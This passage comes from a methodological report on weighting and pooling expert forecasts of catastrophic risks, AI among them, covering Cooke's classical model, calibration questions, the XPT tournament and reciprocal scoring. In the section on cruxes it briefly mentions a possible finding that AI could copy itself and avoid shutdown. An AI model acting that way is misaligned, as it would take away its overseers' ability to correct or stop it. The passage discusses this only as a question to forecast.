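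A study for the World Health Organization (WHO) had even worse results. Its 72 experts estimated how people in different parts of the world catch diseases from food. One calibration question was about how much of the food supply in South-East Asia was rice. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that only four of the experts scored above 0.05. They think this was partly because the experts answered online instead of in interviews, and because neither the experts nor the people running the sessions had used the method before. A panel of AI experts recruited from around the world could easily face the same problems.

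The WHO experts who gave the narrowest ranges tended to be the least accurate, so giving more weight to experts who seemed more certain would have made the results worse.

Averaging experts' distributions helps a lot, even when most of the experts are badly calibrated. Overconfident experts tend to give narrow ranges in different places, so the average is wide and often contains the true value. Equal weighting gave the WHO panels acceptable statistical accuracy, but it cut the average information score from 1.56 for individual experts to about 0.5. Performance weighting gave a score of 1.14 and only slightly worse statistical accuracy than equal weighting.

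This improvement would be an illusion if the high scorers had just been lucky. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took the panel's answers to each question and assigned them at random to imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If real experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the studies, the experts' average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas luck alone would produce only two or three such studies.

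This is good evidence that some people are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, at least within a single set of questions, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) analysed 6,761 forecasts and found that performance varied more between questions than between experts. An expert's score might therefore change substantially with different questions.

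### Clemen's criticism and Cooke's reply

Performance weighting can easily look good when it is tested on the same questions that set the weights. On that test, it beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's collection. The analyst wants to know whether the weights also work for the target questions, but nobody can check that. The best substitute is to set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest.

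In a debate with Cooke, the decision analyst Robert Clemen (2008, *Comment on Cooke's classical method*) asked whether the method works on questions that weren't used to set the weights, and whether it gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question.

To compare performance weighting with equal weighting, Clemen removed one calibration question from a study, calculated the experts' weights from the remaining questions, and used those weights to predict the answer to the removed one. When Clemen repeated this for every question in 14 studies, performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of them, which could easily happen by chance.

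In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) accepted the figures but argued that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Removing a question improves the scores of experts who answered it badly, which gives them more influence over the combined answer to that question.

Cooke later illustrated this with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing on heads, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the evidence favours the first expert by four to one, and the pooled probability of heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the removed toss, which was tails. Removing one of the heads causes the opposite error. Over all ten tosses, the pooled forecasts give the actual results about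 a hundredth of the probability that equal weights would give them, although neither expert is better than the other.

The coin example is convincing because it shows a bias against performance weighting even when there is no real difference to find. However, it doesn't show how large the bias was in Clemen's 14 studies.

Cooke preferred to set the weights with half of the questions, test them on the other half, and then swap the halves. Thirteen studies had enough questions for this, and performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least 20 wins would be about 0.5%. But each study supplied two comparisons with the same experts, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

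Other researchers got mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used Clemen's approach on 28 studies and found that performance weighting did significantly better, but the difference was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40 studies. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible way of dividing the questions in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45 of them.

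Colson and Cooke's test is a compromise between these approaches. They set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the other 20%. A study with ten questions has 45 possible sets of eight, so they ran the test 45 times and averaged the results. They scored each pool by multiplying its statistical accuracy score by its information score. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about one time in 1,000. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, it scored higher in 42.

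Performance weighting won these comparisons because it produced narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, pools with performance weights had about twice as much information as those with equal weights but only about three quarters of the statistical accuracy. In the larger collection, their average statistical accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5, so both methods did well. But performance weighting wins only if extra information can make up for lost accuracy, as it can in an index that multiplies the two. An analyst who estimates the risk of a global catastrophe may reasonably reject that trade-off, because a range that is too narrow could leave out the catastrophe.

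Performance weighting also works much better for some panels than others. Its index ranged from less than half to more than seven times that of equal weighting. Neither the number of experts nor the number of calibration questions explained the difference. Performance weighting helped more when the panel's best expert was well calibrated, which makes sense because the method relies on giving good experts more weight.

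Performance weighting may also improve best guesses. In Eggstaff's tests on held-out questions, the median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the true value than the equal-weighted median 74% of the time. The comparison by Cooke and colleagues suggests that the benefit is small. Averaging the experts' medians gives a typical error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting does, and 1.46 times as large as an equal-weighted average of their full distributions does. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and averaging the full distributions, and performance weighting then reduces the remaining error by only about 12%.

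Clemen's question about honesty is harder to settle. In the long run, experts maximise their expected weight by stating their true beliefs, but this isn't guaranteed with only ten questions. Suppose an expert's ranges contain all ten true values, with five on each side of the medians. The expert's statistical accuracy score is 0.55. If the expert had deliberately missed one value on each side, the score would have been 0.83.

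Cooke argues that scoring each question separately can favour the wrong person, even though it would encourage honesty on every question. Suppose two forecasters give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. Each says 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The quadratic score, a common method of scoring each forecast separately, gives the first forecaster 0.665 and the second 0.835, where higher is better.

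Cooke considers this result absurd, but anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be right to prefer the second forecaster. The best way to score forecasters therefore depends on what the user needs. In a comparison of catastrophic risks, the size of the stated probability matters as much as whether it is above or below 50%, so calibration deserves more weight than it does in the umbrella decision.

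Researchers are still looking for better scores. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) compared five measures, including the chi-square test, on 6,864 estimates and found that the measures behave differently. Nane and Cooke report that one alternative, based on the distance between an expert's distribution and the true value, is competitive with the classical model. It also penalizes experts less for consistently guessing too high or too low.

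### Quantities and events

Cooke built the classical model for continuous quantities, so it doesn't suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050.

Scoring AI experts on continuous calibration questions and applying the weights to their probabilities of catastrophe would mix two question formats. Hanea and Nane argue against mixing formats, because there is no reason to assume that people who are good at one kind of task are good at another. They cite two studies in which experts who did better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to do worse at judging how those quantities were related.

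The analyst could instead ask experts for the death toll of the deadliest AI disaster. But the classical model cuts off the most extreme outcomes if experts give only the usual three percentiles. Suppose the lowest 5th percentile on the panel is 10 deaths and the highest 95th percentile is 1 million. On a logarithmic scale, extending this range by 10% raises the upper limit to about 3 million. The pooled distribution then gives zero probability to 800 million deaths, whatever the experts believe about that outcome. The analyst could also ask for a 99.9th percentile, but ten calibration questions can't show whether an expert's 99.9th percentiles are well calibrated.

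Cooke also proposed a version for the probabilities of events. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, describe how it works. Experts place each event in one of ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and the analyst represents each bin by its midpoint. If an expert puts 20 events in the lowest bin, about one of them should happen. For a bin with n events, a midpoint of p and a share s that happened, the analyst calculates:

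2n × [s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))]

For example, if four of the 20 events happen, the result is 5.6. The analyst adds up the results for all bins and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. A different measure also replaces the information score.

Hanea and Nane knew of only a couple of real applications, partly because the scores are reliable only with tens or even hundreds of calibration questions. They tried the method and their own alternative, which uses the same bins, on forecasts of political events, and the two sometimes gave completely different results. One participant who had answered 13 questions scored 0.94 on Cooke's version and 0.21 on theirs. The bins are also far too wide for rare catastrophes, since an expert who gives AI a 9% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and one who gives it 0.01% would both choose the lowest bin.

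## What calibration questions can show about a risk with no precedent

Scoring experts on calibration questions makes sense only if the people who answer them well also give better answers to the target question. Hanea and Nane list this among the main assumptions of the classical model. The assumption is plausible for volcanologists, who use much the same records to judge how often small and large eruptions happen. It is less plausible for AI experts, because someone could predict AI companies' revenue accurately for years and still have no idea whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

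A good track record helps predict performance on similar questions. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament that showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify unusually good forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends running similar tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, but calls extending track records to distant questions an open problem.

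Skill at one forecasting task sometimes fails to carry over to a similar one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test of AI forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. The models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary questions about what will happen. Many questions about AI risk are conditional.

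### Four kinds of question

Whether it comes from the same field as the target question or a neighbouring one, a calibration question can ask for a prediction, whose answer nobody has yet, or a retrodiction, whose answer exists but is unknown to the experts. Hanea and Nane rate the four combinations as follows:

| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same field | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
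| Neighbouring field | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

In one hypothetical example, a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the WHO is due to publish the figures for 2015 to 2018 in December, the analyst can ask the experts to predict them. For a panel on Salmonella, the analyst could draw retrodictions from unpublished reports on outbreaks in Dutch provinces. Those questions would be in the same field as the target if the panel were estimating infections in those provinces, but in a neighbouring field if it were estimating infections across the European Union.

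In another of their examples, a parasite had only recently appeared in a particular species of oyster. No data existed on that combination, so the analysts asked calibration questions about the same parasite in a different oyster and a different parasite in the same oyster. A lack of precedent therefore doesn't always rule out good calibration questions. But the parasite and the oyster were each already familiar, whereas there is no other case of people building machines more capable than themselves.

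These are some questions that an analyst could use for each hazard:

| Hazard | Calibration question | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | How many asteroids over 140 metres across will surveys discover next year? | Same field, prediction |
| Asteroids | How many had they discovered by the end of 2010? | Same field, retrodiction |
| Super-eruptions | How many volcanoes will erupt next year? | Same field, prediction |
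| Super-eruptions | How old is an ash layer that a laboratory is now dating? | Same field, prediction |
| Super-eruptions | How much did grain prices rise in a named country in the two years after Tambora erupted? | Neighbouring field, retrodiction |
| Natural pandemics | How many human cases of bird flu will the WHO confirm next year? | Same field, prediction |
| Natural pandemics | What share of the people infected in a named outbreak died? | Same field, retrodiction |
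| Engineered pandemics | How many laboratory-acquired infections will a national regulator record next year? | Neighbouring field, prediction |
| Engineered pandemics | How many people did a named laboratory accident infect? | Neighbouring field, retrodiction |
| AI | What will be the highest score on a named benchmark a year from now? | Neighbouring field, prediction |
| AI | How much will the largest cloud companies spend on data centres next year? | Neighbouring field, prediction |
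| AI | How many incidents did a public database of AI failures add last year? | Neighbouring field, retrodiction |

The asteroid questions are close to their target because the number of asteroids already found helps determine how many are left, and so how often one will hit Earth. Volcanologists also have plenty of material for such questions. A 2023 panel on Kolumbo, an active underwater volcano in the Aegean Sea, answered calibration questions taken from a worldwide catalogue of eruptions (Bevilacqua, de’ Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, 2025, *Kolumbo Volcano, Greece*). The panel had 20 calibration questions and 64 target questions in total (Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026, *Software-driven structured expert judgment*).

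Even for natural hazards, though, most of these questions test only how well experts judge an event's frequency. The estimated risk from super-eruptions depends much more on how many people would starve afterwards, and the closest available question to that is about grain prices in the 1810s. An expert could do well on questions about past eruptions and still be badly wrong about famine.

For AI, the questions don't even test the frequency. A benchmark score is evidence about what AI systems can do, which is only one step towards a catastrophe. Questions about incidents are closer to harm, but the incidents are so small that an expert could predict their number without learning much about the worst possible ones. Two experts could give identical answers to all three AI questions and still differ by a factor of 100 on the target.

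### How many questions it would take

Suppose an analyst wanted to know which of two forecasters is right about extinction by AI, and had ideal calibration questions about other possible catastrophes, each as rare as extinction by AI and independent of the rest. One forecaster gives every event a probability of 3%, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI in the XPT. The other gives every event 0.38%, the superforecasters' median.

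The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it for rare events because it is more sensitive than the quadratic score to differences between small probabilities. The scores for one event would be:

| Result | Forecaster who says 3% | Forecaster who says 0.38% | Difference |
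|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | ln 0.03 = −3.507 | ln 0.0038 = −5.573 | 2.066 in favour of 3% |
| It doesn't happen | ln 0.97 = −0.0305 | ln 0.9962 = −0.0038 | 0.0267 in favour of 0.38% |

If 3% is right, the event happens 3% of the time, so that forecaster's average lead per question is:

0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267 ≈ 0.036 nats

(A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.) If 0.38% is right, the other forecaster's average lead is:

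0.9962 × 0.0267 − 0.0038 × 2.066 ≈ 0.019 nats

The total lead is the logarithm of the odds that the evidence gives in favour of one forecaster. An analyst who starts with no preference and wants odds of 20 to 1 needs a lead of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. On average, that takes about 83 events if 3% is right (3.0 ÷ 0.036) and about 160 if 0.38% is right (3.0 ÷ 0.019).

The number is so large because most of the events don't happen, and each one that doesn't is very weak evidence. If none of them happened, 113 events would be enough to favour 0.38% by 20 to 1. But even if 0.38% is right, there is a 35% chance that at least one of 113 events happens, and each one that does would take another 78 non-events to offset.

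Scores on real questions would also be correlated, because AI benchmarks, spending and revenue all depend partly on how fast AI is improving. If every pair of scores on 83 questions had a correlation of 0.2, the average of all 83 would be only about as reliable as the average of five independent scores.

The target question will be resolved only once. If humanity survives until 2100, that will favour the 0.38% forecast over the 3% forecast by a factor of just 1.03. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The only result anyone could record would therefore slightly favour the lower forecast, whichever one is right.

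It takes fewer questions to tell forecasters apart when they disagree strongly about events that are fairly likely. If one forecaster says 90% on each question and another says 50%, it takes an average of six to eight independent questions. If they say 52% and 48%, it takes about 940. Short-range questions can therefore be useful, but only if the people who disagree about catastrophe also disagree about the answers.

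### How the XPT's short-range forecasts turned out

The XPT's participants also made forecasts on many questions that would be settled within a few years. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with those answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about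 one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would also give a 0% chance of extinction every year, and would score perfectly until extinction happened. A set of questions like this one can therefore make sceptics look like better forecasters than they are.

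Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems achieved. The first three are scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY).

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
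| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four questions aren't independent, since a general advance in language models would raise all four results. If they were, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If they amount to a single question, the results favour that view by only two to four times. The experts clearly forecast AI capabilities better, but a few benchmarks can't show how much better.

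The experts did worse on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. People who expect technology to advance quickly will do well on AI questions and badly on these. Averaging the two kinds of question hides that difference, so the choice of questions matters when an analyst uses them to set weights for a forecast of AI risk.

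The organisers also checked whether accuracy was related to estimates of catastrophic risk. They divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy in the XPT therefore gives analysts no reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones.

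Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-range risks. Scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which weakens any correlation with them. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. Also, only some of the questions were about AI.

The next large set of answers will arrive in 2030, but some of those questions can't show which group is more accurate either. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then. A more useful question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

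### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after the XPT. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

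The review includes Todd's own mistakes as a member of the LEAP panel. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both predictions were higher than those of most other panellists.

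Forecasts about mathematical research were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one by the end of the year. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one that September. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail there, though some specialists disagree that there is a problem.

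Business forecasts were also too low, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Some forecasts were too high. The scenario *AI 2027* described an unusually rapid path to machines that surpass humans. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, estimates that measurable progress was happening at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

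Todd's list is not a random sample of forecasts, and its entries are strongly linked. Todd attributes many of the errors to uncertainty about whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. Nobody could tell in early 2025, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and a dozen forecasts turned out too low for much the same reason.

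Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. They underestimated AI's capabilities more than its effects on the world. A catastrophe requires both, so people who underestimated benchmark scores did not necessarily underestimate the danger by a similar factor.

Results like these can still change a risk forecast if the expert has given separate estimates for slow and rapid progress. The LEAP experts' median risk estimates for 2100 were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Someone who shared those estimates and thought rapid progress was 25% likely would put the overall risk at 4%. If recent results convinced them that rapid progress was 50% likely, their estimate should rise to 6%. Calibration questions can test the probability of rapid progress within a few years, but they can't test the 2% or 10% risk estimates.

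### Looking for questions that divide the two sides

Better calibration questions would draw clearly different answers from people who fear AI and people who don't. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought both groups together to look for such questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results of this adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

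The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group had 11 experts. The organisers found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, held video calls and proposed events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

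The two groups barely changed their minds. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change their estimates. One of the best cruxes that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by an average of about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or 5%.

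Progress on most AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were poor cruxes, although people often argue about them. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (the sceptics thought this 90% likely and the concerned group 88%). A new benchmark record might lead both groups to expect such systems sooner, but it wouldn't help them settle whether those systems would kill anyone.

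The two groups disagreed mostly about questions that were further in the future or harder to measure. The concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, and the sceptics in about 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought more about the large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40% for a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI.

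Most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030, and one group may turn out to have been much more accurate than the other. Even if that happens, the organisers say it is an open question how far anyone should trust that group's forecast for 2100. They also found that each group would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. That is reasonable when people can't investigate everything themselves, but it also means that a whole community can stay wrong.

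In a related project, researchers interviewed people individually and built questions from their answers. A conditional tree starts with a distant outcome and works back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give an example of a useless tree that uses the result of a baseball championship, which would not change anyone's forecast of AI catastrophe.

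In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the probability of human extinction by AI. They turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

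These estimates give a question's value of information, which depends on both the probability of the event and how much the answer would change the forecaster's belief. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1%. An event with a 20% chance would raise that to 3% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't, an average change of 0.8 percentage points. Another event would raise the risk to 30% but has only a 0.1% chance, so its average change is less than 0.06 points. The question about the first, more ordinary-sounding event is therefore the better one.

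McCaslin and colleagues used a more complicated measure and expressed the results as a percentage of the maximum possible value. They compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. These were among the highest-scoring questions from each source:

| Question | Source | Percentage of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause deaths on a large scale by 2050, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
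| Will AI systems take away important rights or resources from part of a country's population by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning reach a set level by 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will an attempt to make highly capable AI safe succeed? | Website | 0.28% |
| Will a machine pass a Turing test specified in a well-known bet? | Website | 0.27% |

The question about rights and resources has precise conditions, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every website question. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = 0.025).

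This is good evidence that asking people what would change their minds produces better questions than choosing popular ones. But only eight people rated the questions, and most of the scores are very low. The best question also requires AI to kill many people first, so it is useful as a warning but unattractive as a way to choose experts. If a rare warning event doesn't happen, we learn little about which forecaster is right, for the same reason that 83 or 160 perfect questions were needed in the calculation above.

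The two projects also suggest that no single set of questions will satisfy everyone. The sceptics and superforecasters gave more weight to concrete harm caused by AI, whereas the concerned experts also cared about whether researchers learn to make AI systems follow human goals. An analyst who uses only one group's preferred questions may unintentionally favour that group. Each side could supply half the questions, and both should agree on the full set before anyone makes a forecast.

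### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT's organisers used, scores forecasts against other people's forecasts when the answer isn't known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the organiser divides good forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the largest prizes. The organiser can score a forecast for 2100 as soon as the other team has finished.

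Karger, Monrad and colleagues illustrate the incentive with three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or work hard and arrive at 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three answers match, they could win with any of these numbers. But if everyone believes that at least one person will always do the work, and that others who do it will reach the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

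In a June 2021 experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The organisers told one group they would score its forecasts against the real results, and another that they would score its forecasts against those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a prize draw that didn't depend on accuracy.

Both scored groups were more accurate than the control group. On the main measure, the median participant's error was below the control group's average by 0.52 standard deviations under reciprocal scoring, 0.53 when scored against reality, and 0.34 in the control group itself. On a second measure, which covered the full range of each forecast, people scored against reality did slightly better than those under reciprocal scoring, and the difference was statistically significant.

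The result shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring, at least on short-range questions. But someone guessing what a superforecaster will say about next month's oil price will look up the current price, and extinction by AI has no comparable figure to look up. The obvious place to look is a list of earlier estimates, and two teams that use the same list can agree without learning anything.

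Teams of forecasters can agree closely and still be wrong, as a second study shows. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the combined median forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual totals were about 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

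Critics can also object that the method rewards conformity. Karger, Monrad and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. If these matter to the forecaster in proportions a and b, the best answer is:

answer = (a × own estimate + b × expected median of the others) ÷ (a + b)

The two parts are the same if the forecaster expects everyone else to agree. But someone who believes the risk from AI is 10%, expects the other team to say 1%, and cares equally about truth and the prize will answer 5.5%. If they care only about the prize, they will answer 1%. The method therefore hides a minority view even when the minority is right, which is a serious fault for a risk on which informed people's estimates differ by factors of 100 or more.

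In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at about 15%. An error of that size matters little for a death toll, but the difference might be much larger for AI, where people expect others to disagree with them.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information, which reduces the chance that only one side knows an important fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. They also suggest keeping the teams' membership secret, which makes cheating harder. Neither measure helps when both teams have the same evidence and the same mistaken theory.

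Being good at predicting other people's answers may also have little to do with understanding the subject. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about whether computers could have experiences, compared participants' skill at predicting their peers with their other answers. Only four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, and chance would produce two or three. The survey's report suggests that people who predicted their peers well may simply have guessed who else was taking part. Similarly, the XPT superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring may have given a low probability of extinction by AI because they understood their colleagues rather than AI.

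As with LEAP's question about the panel's future vote, organisers can avoid some of these problems by asking forecasters for their own probability as well as their prediction of what others will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose this. If the prize depends only on the prediction, an expert who believes 10% can say so and still win the prize by predicting that everyone else will say 1%.

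## Pooling experts who differ by orders of magnitude

To rank AI against another hazard, an analyst usually has to pool experts' answers into one figure for each. The pooling rule matters little when experts roughly agree, but AI forecasters disagree widely. Among the 88 superforecasters who gave the XPT a probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer.

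Suppose five AI experts put the probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Five volcanologists put the probability of the same outcome from an eruption at 0.03%, 0.04%, 0.05%, 0.06% and 0.08%. (All ten numbers are invented.) Three common rules give these results:

| Rule | AI | Volcanoes | AI risk divided by volcano risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 0.052% | 235 |
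| Median | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 0.049% | 21 |

The volcano figure is about 0.05% under every pooling rule, so AI is either about 20 or about 235 times as dangerous as volcanoes, depending only on how the analyst pools the AI answers.

### What each rule preserves

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts. If each expert's probabilities for a set of exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, the averages do too, but the highest answers dominate the mean. The 50% answer contributes 10 of the 12.2 percentage points, and if that expert had said 5%, the mean would be 3.2%. Lowering the smallest answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million would leave the mean at 12.2%.

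The median is the middle answer. With an odd number of experts, it is at or above a threshold exactly when most of the experts' answers are. Three of the five put the AI risk at 1% or more but only two put it higher, so the median is 1%. In a large panel, one absurd answer can't move the median far. But the median ignores how far away the other answers are, and it can jump when there is a gap between the middle answers. A sixth expert who said 10% would raise it from 1% to 5.5%, while the mean would fall slightly to 11.9% and the geometric mean of odds would rise to only 1.5%.

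The geometric mean of odds works with odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 10% becomes 1 ÷ 9, or 0.111. The analyst multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

This rule gives the same result whether the analyst pools the forecasts before or after the experts update on new evidence, a property known as external Bayesianity. Suppose researchers make a discovery that is twice as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so every expert doubles their odds. The pooled probability rises from 1.0% to 2.0% in either order. Under the arithmetic mean, the result is 17.4% if the experts update first and 21.8% if the analyst pools first.

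But the geometric mean of odds has serious faults too. A single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero, and several XPT participants did answer zero. The method can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when they should. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The pooled probability of each event is 32.5%, so the three add up to 97.5%. The analyst could scale each up to 33.3%, but then the figure for one event would depend on whether the analyst had also asked about the others, so adding volcanoes to a table of catastrophic risks could change the figure for AI.

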